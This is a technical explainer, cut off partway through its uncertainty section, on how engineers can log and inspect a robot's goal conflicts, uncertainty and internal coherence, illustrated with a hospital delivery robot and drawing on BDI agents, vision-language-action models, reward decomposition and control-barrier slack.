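# Making a robot's goal conflicts, uncertainty and coherence visible for inspection and debugging

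## What a robot's internal state is and why people inspect it

A robot's internal state is the information its software holds while it works: where the robot is, what is around it, what orders it has, what it will do next, and how much confidence the software assigns to each of these. Engineers and operators inspect it because they often can't tell from a robot's behaviour what caused it.

Suppose a hospital robot carrying a blood sample to the laboratory has stopped in a corridor. Its battery is at 18%, its map is 20 minutes old, and the sample is due in ten minutes. A person stands ahead, and the robot must keep 1 m away from people. A nurse walking past can see that the robot has stopped, but at least three explanations would fit.

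One is goal conflict, where serving one goal makes another harder or impossible to serve. A goal is a condition the robot is trying to bring about or keep. The corridor may be too narrow to pass the person with 1 m to spare, so the robot cannot both keep its distance and keep moving. A detour might use charge that it needs to reach its dock. Somebody then has to decide which goal gives way. They might ask the person to step aside, hand the sample to the nurse, or change the robot's priorities for next time.

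Uncertainty would produce the same halt. A robot is uncertain to the extent that its information doesn't settle what is true, what is wanted or what will happen. The shape ahead could be a person or a coat on a drip stand, and the side corridor may have been blocked since the robot's map was made 20 minutes ago. The robot needs more information, from a second look, a fresh scan or a member of staff, and changing its priorities would not help.

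Parts of the software can also disagree. Suppose the planner, working from the old map, sends the robot down the side corridor, while the collision check detects a bed across it and cancels every movement. The two modules represent the same corridor differently, although neither registers any uncertainty and no goals compete. This is a failure of coherence, meaning agreement among the robot's beliefs, plans, modules, stated reasons and actions. Fixing it requires a change to the software, such as a rule about which source takes priority. Coherent modules can still be wrong. If both relied on the old map, they would agree, and the robot would drive at the bed.

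A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. An engineer who mistakes an outdated map for a goal conflict might cut the 1 m distance to half a metre, and the robot would still stop in the same place but with a smaller safety margin. The conditions also overlap. An old map creates uncertainty, and it leads to disagreement between modules once another module has newer data.

Hospitals already use delivery robots, and two manufacturers have described robots hesitating. PYMNTS, in *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, reports that a Florida hospital deployed robots to carry specimens, medications and equipment. Diligent Robotics (2026), whose Moxi robots have worked in more than 25 hospitals, said that its first generation often had to move cautiously in busy hallways. The head of a Dutch manufacturer told IO+, in *A robot that 'makes' time* (2026), that other companies' robots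 still stop in doorways. Both companies were promoting a newer machine, and neither gave figures for how often robots halted.

An odd-looking action may also be correct. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described a kitchen robot that goes to open the dishwasher before collecting the cups because it cannot open the door with its hands full. They gave 33 people from academic institutions several such scenarios. Each additional point of surprise, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by about 3.3. The participants read descriptions and did not watch a working robot, so the figure is a rough guide to demand for explanations in a real ward.

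### The parts of the software

Many robots divide the work among five parts. Perception turns camera images, laser scans and battery voltage into statements such as "person, 1.4 m ahead". A belief store keeps those statements together with the map and the robot's orders. A belief is anything the software treats as true, even if it is false. The planner chooses the next steps. The controller turns the current step and the latest sensor readings into movement commands many times a second. A safety monitor runs alongside the other parts and can stop the wheels regardless of the plan.

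The belief store and the planner are usually the easiest to read, because programmers named their variables. A safety monitor tends to hold only a few values, such as a measured distance, a limit and a flag that shows whether the monitor has tripped. The perception system's output has labels, but the values inside the neural network that produces it may not. A hand-written controller has readable targets and errors, whereas a learned one may offer only its commands and many unlabelled numbers.

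Information can be lost as it passes between a robot's modules. *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (Onyedinma, Gavigan and Esfandiari, 2020) describes a mail robot built for the tunnels of Carleton University. Its modules are connected through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which modules publish messages on named channels and which can record those messages for diagnosis. One module reads the battery charge and publishes "batteryOK" above 25% and "batteryLow" otherwise. The part that makes decisions would receive only that label, so a developer who logs only its beliefs could not tell a charge of 18% from one of 3%.

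### BDI agents

The mail robot is a BDI agent, a program that stores its beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to) as separate, readable items. In *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) used this approach to control a mobile robot called Flakey in a space-station scenario. They pointed out that a program can reason about its own beliefs and intentions when it represents them explicitly.

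Wang and colleagues give a compact formal version. The agent has beliefs B, goals G and a library of plans. Each plan π has three components, (τ, γ, β):

- τ is the trigger, an event such as the arrival of a new goal;
- γ is the context condition, the facts that must hold for the plan to apply;
- β is the body, a sequence of actions or smaller plans.

When an event matches the trigger τ and the beliefs entail the context condition γ (written B ⊨ γ), the agent adopts π as its intention. For any action, a developer can therefore look up the same items the program used to act: the intention the action belongs to, the event that triggered that intention and the beliefs that satisfied its context condition.

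The command to stop appears in three of the mail robot's published plans. One applies when the robot reaches its destination, another when it loses the line of tape it follows along the floor, and the third when it arrives at its charging dock. A bystander sees a stopped robot each time, but a developer can check the robot's current intention to find out why it stopped.

But when the battery is low, the delivery plan in the same code replaces the destination with the dock, however urgent the mail. The programmers settled the conflict between delivering and charging in advance, so no variable records at run time that the two goals competed. A hospital robot built this way would turn back with ten minutes left to deliver a sample, and its log would look normal. To make the conflict visible, a designer has to make the program compute it, for instance by estimating how much serving one goal sets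 back another.

### Learned controllers and activations

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network trained to control a robot in place of hand-written rules. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023 as the first VLA, worked. The model received a camera image and a request, such as moving a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and returned eight numbers, seven of which set the gripper's position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

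*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a similar open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model processes them along with the instruction. Because language models produce tokens (units of text), the model has to express movement as tokens. It divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and, as *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, assigns the bins to the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. Other VLAs generate movement differently. In π0, according to *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), a separate network called an action expert refines random noise into a whole segment of continuous commands.

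Activations are the numbers that a robot's network computes on the way from image to movement. Construction Physics, a newsletter, describes the arithmetic for a simple network. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a table of weights, adds a fixed offset to each result, applies a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list on. The numbers have no labels such as "person ahead", and training does not ensure that any single number represents that fact.

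Analyzing a model's activations cannot recover a quantity that the model never received. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives only one current image and the instruction at each step. If such a model drove the hospital robot, it would receive the battery level, the deadline and the age of the map only if someone wrote them into the instruction or a camera happened to show them.

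Outward signs of a robot's internal state are no more reliable with these models than with older ones. In one RT-2 trial, the gripper picked up a strawberry and lurched back and forth for several seconds before dropping it into the right container. The lurching looked like indecision, but slow computation alone may have caused it. Understanding AI reports that even the smallest version of RT-2 produced only about five actions a second, against an ideal of about 50, and that this made the robot's motions jerky. The article does not isolate the cause in that trial.

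In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) judged that methods for interpreting vision-language-action models (VLAs) fall far short of what classical robotics offers through its explicit models of motion and control. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) still described the internal mechanisms of VLAs as largely a black box.

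### Three sources of a reading

To find out whether the hospital robot has registered the person ahead, someone can check a variable the software uses, an estimate made from activations, or the robot's own account.

A variable in use is the most direct of these. The planner reads the entry "person ahead" before it chooses a step, and the log can store the same entry. The entry may still be false or out of date, like the map, or too coarse, like the mail robot's battery message. It may also have played no part in the action. If the safety monitor stopped the wheels, an accurate record of the planner's current intention could fail to explain the halt. A log therefore needs to show which module issued each command as well as the information the modules held.

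Researchers often have to estimate a learned controller's internal state. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activations. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes DIARC-OpenVLA, whose probes translate OpenVLA's hidden layers into symbolic states that people can monitor, without changing the model. Probes make mistakes, however. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found readable information about states and actions in two kinds of vision-language-action model, but how well the method worked depended on the model, the dataset and the feature.

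A correct estimate can also mislead. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could decode grounding (the link between words and the things they refer to) with over 99% success, but the fault was later, in the pathway that leads to action. So a probe on the hospital robot might detect the person every time while the wheels respond to something else, and the probe's accuracy score would not reveal this.

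The robot's own account is the text or speech it produces about its reasons. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* treats written reasoning as a well-known way to make a VLA more interpretable, and *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) adapted OpenVLA to generate reasoning and action tokens in a single sequence. This does not show that the reasoning determined the movement. The network could write "waiting for the person to pass" because of one part of the image and keep the wheels still because of another. An explanation is faithful when it reflects what produced the action, and fluent wording is poor evidence of faithfulness.

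It matters how the account was produced. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how an algorithm can select, from a BDI agent's log of past beliefs, goals and actions, the ones that explain a given step. Such an account can be no better than the log and the selection. In layered designs such as RT-H, which the VLA survey also covers, a high-level part writes intermediate instructions for the part that moves the robot. These instructions are an input to the movement, so they belong with the variables in use, even if the lower part sometimes fails to follow them.

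### From CogX to mixed systems

Before VLAs existed, the European CogX project had built robots that kept a record of what they did not know. Wyatt, Aydemir and colleagues called this self-understanding in a 2010 manuscript, *Self-Understanding & Self-Extension*. By their definition, the system represents what it does and does not know, represents how its actions would change that, and reasons with both.

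The researchers' robot Dora explored offices. Its map contained "placeholders" for unvisited places that probably existed, as well as rooms whose type was not yet known. The planner allowed a variable to have the value "unknown", and a companion variable recorded whether the value was known. Dora could therefore adopt the goal of knowing what kind of room it was in, and plan to run a room-recognition routine there, without predicting the result. The hospital robot could use the same method. If its map kept the entry "side corridor: clear" for 20 minutes, nothing would show that the entry was old. Letting the entry lapse to "unknown" would give the planner a reason to send the robot to look.

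A second robot, George, learned the colours and shapes of objects on a table by questioning a human tutor. If a colour matched nothing it had learned, George asked which colour it was. If a colour resembled blue but the match was unreliable, George asked whether it was blue. George based these questions on a probability for each learned colour and one for an "unknown" model. Before George looked at an object, the probability of "unknown" was exp(−½(N/σ)²), where N is the number of observations so far and σ is a constant that the user chooses. This probability is about 0.61 when N equals σ and about 0.01 when N is three times σ, so it depends partly on the user's guess about how quickly George learns. People can read such probabilities easily, but they may not be calibrated, meaning that they may not match how often the robot is right.

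CogX also had early versions of the other two quantities. A component called the binder merged information from different senses about one object. Combinations of incompatible features received a probability near zero, and this probability served as a measure of internal consistency. The design called for every goal to have an importance value and an urgency value, but the working version of Dora used only importance, derived from how much new information a goal would bring. That was probably enough for exploring an office, but a task with a deadline, such as delivering a blood sample within ten minutes, also needs an urgency value.

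Later work moved much of this content into neural networks. Google's PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, wrote commands in English, and a smaller model on the robot turned them into movement. According to Understanding AI, the RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to produce movements directly. The team reported significant improvements in handling new objects, scenes and instructions. The change also removed the English commands, which a person could have read.

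Layered designs such as RT-H restore a step of that kind. Sridharan, in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, argues for going further and treating deep networks as one tool among several, inside architectures that can express decisions as beliefs and goals. In his example, the robot plans abstract actions by logical reasoning over a coarse description of the world, and carries out each one by probabilistic reasoning over a finer description. The essay draws largely on his own systems, and it argues for a research direction more than it compares that approach with current VLAs.

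A hospital robot of the mixed kind might keep its battery level, deadline, map age and 1 m rule in a belief store, use a planner to choose each step, and pass an instruction such as "open the door" to a VLA. A developer could read the log in plain terms up to that instruction. After that, the log would contain camera images, activations and motor commands.

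## Recording conflict between goals

The Carleton mail robot kept no record that charging had competed with a delivery. Engineers can create such a record by comparing goals written as logical conditions, keeping a separate score for each goal, or measuring how far the controller relaxes one requirement to satisfy another.

### Four kinds of conflict

A robot can be given two goals that it cannot achieve together. For example, one nurse orders a hospital robot to be at the laboratory at 10:00, and another orders it to be on Ward 3 at the same time. To detect this conflict, the software has to store each goal as a condition that it can test, along with the fact that the robot can be in only one place at a time. Many BDI programs instead treat a goal as an event that triggers a plan. Such a program can run "deliver" but does not record what a delivery should achieve, so it has nothing to compare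 with the second order.

Goals can also compete for a resource such as charge, time or space in a corridor. The software then needs the amount available, an estimate of what each goal will use, and any reserve the robot must keep. Maintaining a resource can also be a goal. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) classify "the battery is sufficiently charged" as a need, which is a goal hardwired by the robot's designer. A program that stores this need as a goal can list charging as competing with delivery.

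One plan may undo a condition that another plan depends on. Handing over the sample requires the robot to be at the laboratory hatch. If the charging plan starts while the robot waits for a technician, the robot drives off and the hand-over fails, even if the battery held enough charge for both. For this kind of conflict, the software needs to know the preconditions and effects of each step and how long each condition has to last.

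Finally, an order can break a standing rule, as when a nurse sends the robot through an isolation ward it must not enter. The software has to store the rule as a forbidden state and predict whether the order leads there. It should also record who issued the order and whether the rule takes priority. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes such a check in DIARC, a robot software architecture. Each action has preconditions, conditions that must hold while it runs, expected results and a probability of success. Before each step, a component called the goal manager tests the preconditions and checks whether the step would lead to a forbidden state.

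The robot must also keep its record of a goal after setting the goal aside. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in CAN, a language for describing BDI agents. When an intention could go no further, CAN's original rules discarded it without showing whether it had succeeded or failed. The paper adds four status values: pending, active, success and failure. DIARC's list also includes "suspended", which a conflict record needs because a delivery set aside for charging has neither succeeded nor failed. The log should also record which goal displaced the suspended one.

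### Goal-interaction reasoning in BDI agents

Winikoff (2011) reported in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that Jason, JACK and 2APL, then common platforms for building BDI agents, did not try to detect interactions between goals. Programmers had to do this themselves, although detection methods already existed. For example, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003) dealt with plans that undo each other's conditions in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*.

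Their approach relies on a goal-plan tree. A goal stands at the top, the plans that could achieve it come below, and each plan branches into its own subgoals. The check then works as follows:

1. The programmer states what each plan requires and what it changes.
2. The software passes this information up the tree. An effect is definite if every way of achieving the goal produces it, and potential if only some ways do.
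3. When one step has made a condition true and a later step needs it, the agent protects the condition until the later step has run.
4. Before starting a step for another goal, the agent compares the step's effects with the protected conditions. If the step would undo one of them, the agent postpones it.
5. As the robot finishes steps and rules out options, the agent updates the summaries.

In the hatch example, the agent protects "robot at hatch" from the moment the robot arrives until the technician takes the sample. The charging plan would undo that condition, so the agent postpones it. A log of the check can record the protected condition, the goal it serves and the postponed step.

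The same tree can give a lower and an upper estimate of resource use. Suppose the delivery takes 4 percentage points of charge by the main corridor or 9 by the detour, the trip from the laboratory to the dock takes 6, and the robot must reach the dock with at least 5%. It starts at 18%, so it can use 13 points. Delivering and docking take at least 10 points and at most 15, so a conflict is possible but not certain. Once the robot commits to the detour, the lower estimate also rises to 15, and the conflict is certain because only 13 points are available.

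*Continuous Refinement of Agent Resource Estimates* (Morley, Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2006) aims to maintain guaranteed bounds of this kind and make them as informative as possible. Loose bounds are safe, but an agent that relied on them would turn down work it had enough charge to do. *Resolving Resource Incompatibilities in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla, 2020) gives an algorithm that identifies resource incompatibilities among all the goals an agent is pursuing.

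### Requirements that the robot cannot meet together

Comparing goals two at a time can miss a conflict that involves three. Suppose the person in the main corridor stays put, and the hospital robot has four requirements:

- A: deliver the sample within ten minutes;
- B: keep 1 m away from people;
- C: reach the dock with at least 5% charge;
- D: make no sound near the wards.

Taking the main corridor breaks B. Taking the detour leaves the robot with 3% charge at the dock, which breaks C. Charging first breaks A. No plan meets all four requirements, although the robot could meet any two of A, B and C.

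To find which requirements conflict, a solver can remove one at a time and look for a plan that meets the rest. If there is still no plan, the solver leaves that requirement out; otherwise, it puts it back. For example, with requirements A, B, C and D, the solver discards D because there is still no plan without it, but keeps A, B and C because removing any one of them makes a plan possible. The result is a minimal unsatisfiable set, a group of requirements that the robot can't meet together but could meet if any one were dropped. A problem may contain several such sets, and finding the smallest takes a longer search.

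The set shows an operator which requirements they could give up. But it depends on facts as well as goals. If the person steps aside, the conflict disappears, so the log should store both the requirements and the facts that the solver used.

Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, studied a case where a fact was missing. They simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped flying robot on the International Space Station, and expressed its tasks in Linear Temporal Logic, a notation for what must always hold or must eventually happen. Each specification pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees about the robot. Software tries to synthesise, or compute, a controller that keeps the guarantees in every environment that fits the assumptions. Synthesis fails if no such controller exists.

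In one scenario, the robot's software listed three modules of the station, Kibo, Harmony and Columbus. A person told the robot that Kibo connected to Harmony, then ordered it to go from Kibo to Columbus. The map had no connection to Columbus, so synthesis failed. The software then retried with a copy of the map, adding one possible connection at a time. A direct link from Kibo to Columbus would have made the order possible, so the robot asked whether that link existed, and the person answered no. A link from Harmony to Columbus, the next candidate, would also have made it possible. The person confirmed that this link existed, and the robot set off. The software took about 5.5 seconds to process the order and test the first candidate, about 1.7 seconds to test the second, and roughly 1.5 seconds to word each question.

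The problem in this scenario was an incomplete map, not a conflict between goals. An operator who saw only that the order was impossible might have withdrawn it, even though nothing was wrong with it. The software did not compute a minimal unsatisfiable set, and it could repair only one missing link at a time. The study covered three scenarios, all with the same three modules, so it gives little idea of how long such a search would take in a hospital with hundreds of doors.

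A conflict can also arise from a requirement the operator does not know about. In Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Using Logic to Handle Conflicts between System, Component, and Infrastructure Goals*, an operator told a wheeled robot to go to the end of a dark hallway, keep its lights off at all times and try to report any wounded people. The robot searched the first room with an infrared camera. The experimenter then disabled that camera, and the software switched to an ordinary one, which needs light. When the robot entered a second room, this need triggered a request to turn on the light. The goal manager detected that the request contradicted the order to keep the lights off. The robot told the operator about both goals and asked what to do, and the operator cancelled the order.

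The check worked because the programmers had written the operator's orders and the camera's need for light in the same logical language. They had done this only for the vision component, and they described only one run. The vision software monitored the light level throughout, but the problem reached the goal manager only when the robot needed to see. Schermerhorn and Scheutz chose this delay to avoid bothering a busy operator about a conflict that might never matter. Logging the conflict would not interrupt the operator, so a log could record it as soon as the camera changes.

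### Keeping a separate value for each goal

Logical checks usually give a yes-or-no result. A graded result is possible for robots that use reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error using numerical rewards. Many such programs estimate Q(s, a), the expected total future reward after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Because Q(s, a) is a single total, it doesn't show the trade-offs included in it.

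In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues kept a separate estimate Q<sub>c</sub> for each type of reward c, such as progress, fuel or safety. The estimates add up to the usual total:

Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a)

Their algorithm, drQ, updates its estimates of these values after each action. It first adds up the estimates for each possible next action to find the best one overall, a⁺. It then moves every Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a) towards r<sub>c</sub> + γQ<sub>c</sub>(s′, a⁺), where r<sub>c</sub> is the reward of that type just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Because every update uses the same a⁺, all the estimates describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the values become correct when the program stores them in a table. The proof does not cover the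 neural-network version, although that version's error fell to nearly zero in a small grid world.

An older method, HRA, updates each goal's estimate as if the agent would choose every later action for that goal alone. In the grid world, an HRA agent reached the cell next to a treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its treasure estimate was based on collecting the treasure later and its gold estimate on going to collect some gold, so their sum included both prizes, even though the agent could not collect gold after the treasure ended the episode. A conflict record built on these values would have shown pushing against the wall as a gain with almost no loss.

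Suppose the hospital robot has learned sound values and is choosing between delivering now and charging first. Compared with charging first, delivering now scores +8 on the task, −8 on battery and −1 on safety. The net score is −1, so the robot charges. Later it compares two routes that differ only by −1 on battery. The net score is again −1, but this time the goals don't conflict, because the worse route has no advantage on any of them.

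The difference shows up if the log keeps the total for and the total against and takes the smaller of the two:

conflict = min(total for, total against)

Delivering now has 8 points for it and 9 against, so the score is 8. The worse route has 0 for and 1 against, so the score is 0.

Juozapaitis and colleagues calculate the same quantity for a different purpose. They add up the reasons against the preferred action, call the sum its disadvantage, and look for the smallest set of favourable reasons that outweighs it. Charging first has a disadvantage of 8 because it delays the task. Its battery advantage is also 8, so the single point of safety is needed to outweigh the disadvantage. An engineer could see from this record that a small error in the safety estimate could reverse the choice.

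The separate values can also expose faults in the rewards. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, designers add shaping rewards, such as points for moving closer to the pad, to make learning easier. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards determined almost every decision made by agents that had learned to land well. Even close to the pad, speed and distance influenced decisions far more than the penalty for crashing. They also noticed that the HRA agent had large positive estimates for rewards that could only be negative, and traced these to errors that the training procedure had amplified. A log could automatically flag estimates with an impossible sign.

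*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the software chooses actions and another estimates their value. These methods suit continuous movement, so robots often use them. But the part that chooses actions does not use the estimates at run time, so a conflict between the estimates may not show why the robot made a particular movement.

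### Slack in constrained control

Some controllers choose a robot's movements by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second. They pick the command that minimises an objective function while satisfying a list of inequalities. Two kinds of function can supply these inequalities.

A control Lyapunov function V(x) measures how far the robot's state x is from its goal. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, where some command can always make it fall. The controller's target is for V to fall at a rate of at least cV, written V̇ ≤ −cV, where V̇ is the rate of change of V and c is a positive constant.

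A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive in the region where the robot may be and negative outside it. The controller must keep ḣ ≥ −αh, where α is another positive constant. This lets the robot approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, so a robot that starts inside the region stays there.

When the two requirements conflict, safety usually has to take priority. Engineers therefore add a slack variable δ to the first requirement, giving V̇ ≤ −cV + δ, and penalize the controller for using it. The size of δ indicates how much progress the robot has given up.

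Suppose the robot is returning to a ward 10 m along a corridor, and staff have set a stop line at 6 m. Its position is x and its speed is u. Let V = (x − 10)²/2 and h = 6 − x, and set both constants to 1. The controller then chooses u to minimise u² + 10δ², subject to:

- (x − 10)u ≤ −(x − 10)²/2 + δ, which calls for progress towards the ward;
- u ≤ 6 − x, which keeps the robot behind the line.

Without slack, the first condition requires a speed of at least (10 − x)/2. The table compares that with the speed the stop line permits.

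| Position | Speed needed for progress | Speed the line permits | Speed chosen | Slack δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4 m/s | 4 m/s | 3.99 m/s | 0.05 |
| 3 m | 3.5 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 3.5 |
| 6 m | 2 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 8 |

At 2 m, a speed of 4 m/s would satisfy both conditions with no slack. The controller still uses a little slack because going slightly slower reduces the u² term. Lowering the penalty weight from 10 to 1 would raise the slack to about 0.5, even though the goals still wouldn't conflict, so anyone reading the log needs a threshold below which to ignore slack.

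Beyond 2 m, the stop line limits the robot's speed. The slack then equals the shortfall in speed multiplied by the remaining distance, which is 0.5 × 7 at 3 m and 2 × 4 at 6 m. Someone who saw the robot standing still 4 m short of the ward could learn from the log that the stop line had overridden its progress.

Slack can have causes other than the stop line. The speeds in the table are far too high for a hospital, so a real controller would add a speed limit. With a limit of 1 m/s, the slack at the start of the corridor would be 40, much more than at the stop line, because the robot could not go as fast as the first condition requires. The log should therefore record both δ and which limit restricted the speed.

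### What each method misses

A logical check finds only conflicts between conditions that someone has written down, and it can report a conflict that does not exist if one of its facts is wrong. It also does not measure how far a condition is from being met. Missing a deadline by a second or by an hour counts equally as failure, unless the programmer defines levels in between.

Reward decomposition shows how strongly goals conflict, but only for the actions that the robot compares. If "hand the sample to the nurse" is not on the list, the robot will appear to face a hard choice between delivering and charging, even though it had an easy alternative. The values are also learned estimates and may be inaccurate in situations that were rare in training.

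Slack comes from the same calculation as the command, so the two are directly linked. But slack covers only the present moment and the requirement that has it. In the corridor example, δ would be the same whether the battery was full or nearly empty. If two requirements without slack conflict, the problem has no solution, and the controller needs to use a fallback and log the event.

All three miss goals that nobody specified. For example, the robot might wait at its stop line in front of a door that an emergency team needs. It obeys every rule, its reward estimates agree and its slack has a harmless explanation, but staff would still say it was in the way. No calculation on the stored goals can reveal this. Engineers have to look for it in other evidence, such as records of people pushing the robot aside or cancelling its orders.

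The scores also depend on units and weights. The delivery decision and the stop line both produced a conflict of 8, but one is in reward points and the other in square metres per second, so they can't be compared. Measuring distance in centimetres would turn the second 8 into 80,000. If designers halved the weight on battery and the robot's later behaviour stayed the same, delivering now would score +8, −4 and −1, so the conflict would drop to 5 and the robot would deliver. A useful log records the separate values, their units and the weights used at the time, so that an engineer can recalculate the score.

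These methods also require the software to represent goals, rewards or constraints as separate items. A VLA trained on demonstrations may have none, in which case engineers have to look for conflict inside the network instead.

### Does goal conflict make a robot more stable?

In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, Muraven (2017) argued that designers should want robots to have conflicting goals. He drew on research into human self-control. People hold many independent goals, pursue one at a time and suppress the rest. The suppression weakens over time, which he calls fatigue, so people eventually switch goals. He reasoned that a robot built this way would not pursue one goal to excess or stay stuck in a dead end, and that a badly specified goal would do less damage as one among many.

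Muraven accepted that such a robot would be easily distracted, prone to giving up and less efficient. Two goals might keep undoing each other's progress or paralyse the robot, so it would need extensive control processes to settle conflicts. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

The reward-decomposition results count against part of Muraven's recommendation to model goals as independent agents within one decision-maker. HRA comes close to that design, since it learns each goal's estimates as though that goal were the only one. Its agents got stuck at a wall in one test and crashed the lander in the other. drQ, which makes every estimate follow one shared choice, succeeded at both tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because HRA only adds up the scores and has neither suppression nor fatigue, but it shows that independent goals don't bring stability by themselves.

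A bad goal can still dominate a robot's behaviour when the robot has many other goals. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards dominated even though there were also rewards for landing and a penalty for crashing. In the delivery example, a tenfold error in the battery weight would change −8 to −80, and the robot would charge whenever it had the choice. The conflict score would stay at 8 because the total in favour of delivering would not change, so the error would be visible only in the separate values.

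The robot in the dark hallway offers Muraven some support, because the camera's need for light acted as a check on an order that had become unworkable. But the robot recovered because its software detected the conflict and a person resolved it, which supports the narrower claim that stability depends on how a robot manages conflict. It is still unclear how a robot should do this without asking someone, and Baldassarre and colleagues list choosing between competing desires among the key challenges for robots that learn on their own.

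Engineers could test the idea of fatigue by simulating the hospital robot with and without a rule that makes it more likely to switch goals as time passes, then counting late samples, flat batteries and abandoned trips. The rule might free a robot that has waited too long behind a person, but it might also send a robot back to its dock when it is a minute from the laboratory.

Muraven also expected that changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail, and he counted this resistance to change as a strength. For a hospital it would be a serious drawback. If the log showed that the robot kept putting its battery ahead of urgent samples, someone would need to be able to change that priority.

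## Recording uncertainty

The hospital robot chose between delivering and charging based on estimates, such as the 9 percentage points of charge that the detour would use. If those estimates are doubtful, it is also doubtful whether the two goals conflict. The log therefore needs to show how conclusive the robot's information is on each question, in a form that people can use to decide what to do next.

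### Four kinds of uncertainty

The robot may be uncertain about the state of the world, such as whether the shape ahead is a person. A second look will often settle it.

A robot may also be uncertain about what somebody meant. If a nurse says "take this to the lab" in a hospital that has both a haematology laboratory and a blood bank, the robot has to ask which one the nurse means, because a better camera won't resolve the ambiguity.

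A robot sometimes encounters situations unlike its controller's training data. For example, a controller trained in dry, well-lit corridors may encounter plastic sheeting and a wet floor. Little evidence supports its outputs there, including its confidence figures, so the robot should hand over to a person.

Finally, the robot may understand its order and surroundings but still be unlikely to succeed, perhaps because the lift is slow. It then needs another plan, such as giving the sample to a nurse who is going the same way.

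*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) similarly separates the questions of whether a robot understood the request, whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality, and whether its actions had their intended effects. The last question arises after a movement, when the robot has closed its gripper but may not be holding the sample.

A single confidence score hides these differences. Suppose the log contains these four entries:

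| Proposition | Figure | Response if the figure is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The side corridor is clear | 0.82 | Scan it |
| The nurse meant the haematology laboratory | 0.45 | Ask the nurse |
| The scene is within the range of past successful trips | Yes | Hand over |
| The robot can reach haematology by 10:00 | 0.90 | Choose another plan |

The three probabilities average 0.72. An operator who saw only that number might let the robot go, although it would probably be heading for the wrong laboratory.

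Each confidence figure should be attached to a proposition that can later be marked true or false. An entry that reads "80% that the robot will reach haematology by 10:00" can be checked at 10:00, but "Confidence: 80%" can't be checked at all. The entry should also record when and how the number was produced. Some learned controllers can supply such propositions themselves. Quartey trained robot skills that generate a movement and predict its effects as statements a planner can use.

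### Estimating uncertainty

The standard way to record uncertainty about the state of the world is a probability distribution, which gives each possible state a probability, with the total equal to 1. For example, the map showed the side corridor as clear 20 minutes ago. Suppose a clear corridor has a 1% chance of becoming blocked in any minute and, for simplicity, that nobody unblocks it. The probability that it is still clear is then 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82. This probability falls gradually as the map ages, instead of the entry lapsing to "unknown" all at once.

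The robot then scans the corridor with a sensor that is right 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting that reading in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the sensor reports an obstacle, "clear" gets 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.082 and "blocked" gets 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162. The probability of a clear corridor drops to 0.082 ÷ 0.244, or about 0.34. If the sensor reports no obstacle, the probability rises to 0.98. These results depend on the accuracy of the 1% and 90% figures, and the distribution leaves out any state that nobody listed, such as a corridor that is clear but flooded.

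A learned controller rarely contains a distribution that people can read, so engineers often work from its outputs. For example, they can draw several actions for the same camera image and measure how much they differ. But a wide spread may be harmless. If people in the training data passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a good controller will propose both. Researchers call this variation in the data aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more data would not remove it. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

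Comparing several models trained on the same data helps to separate the two:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

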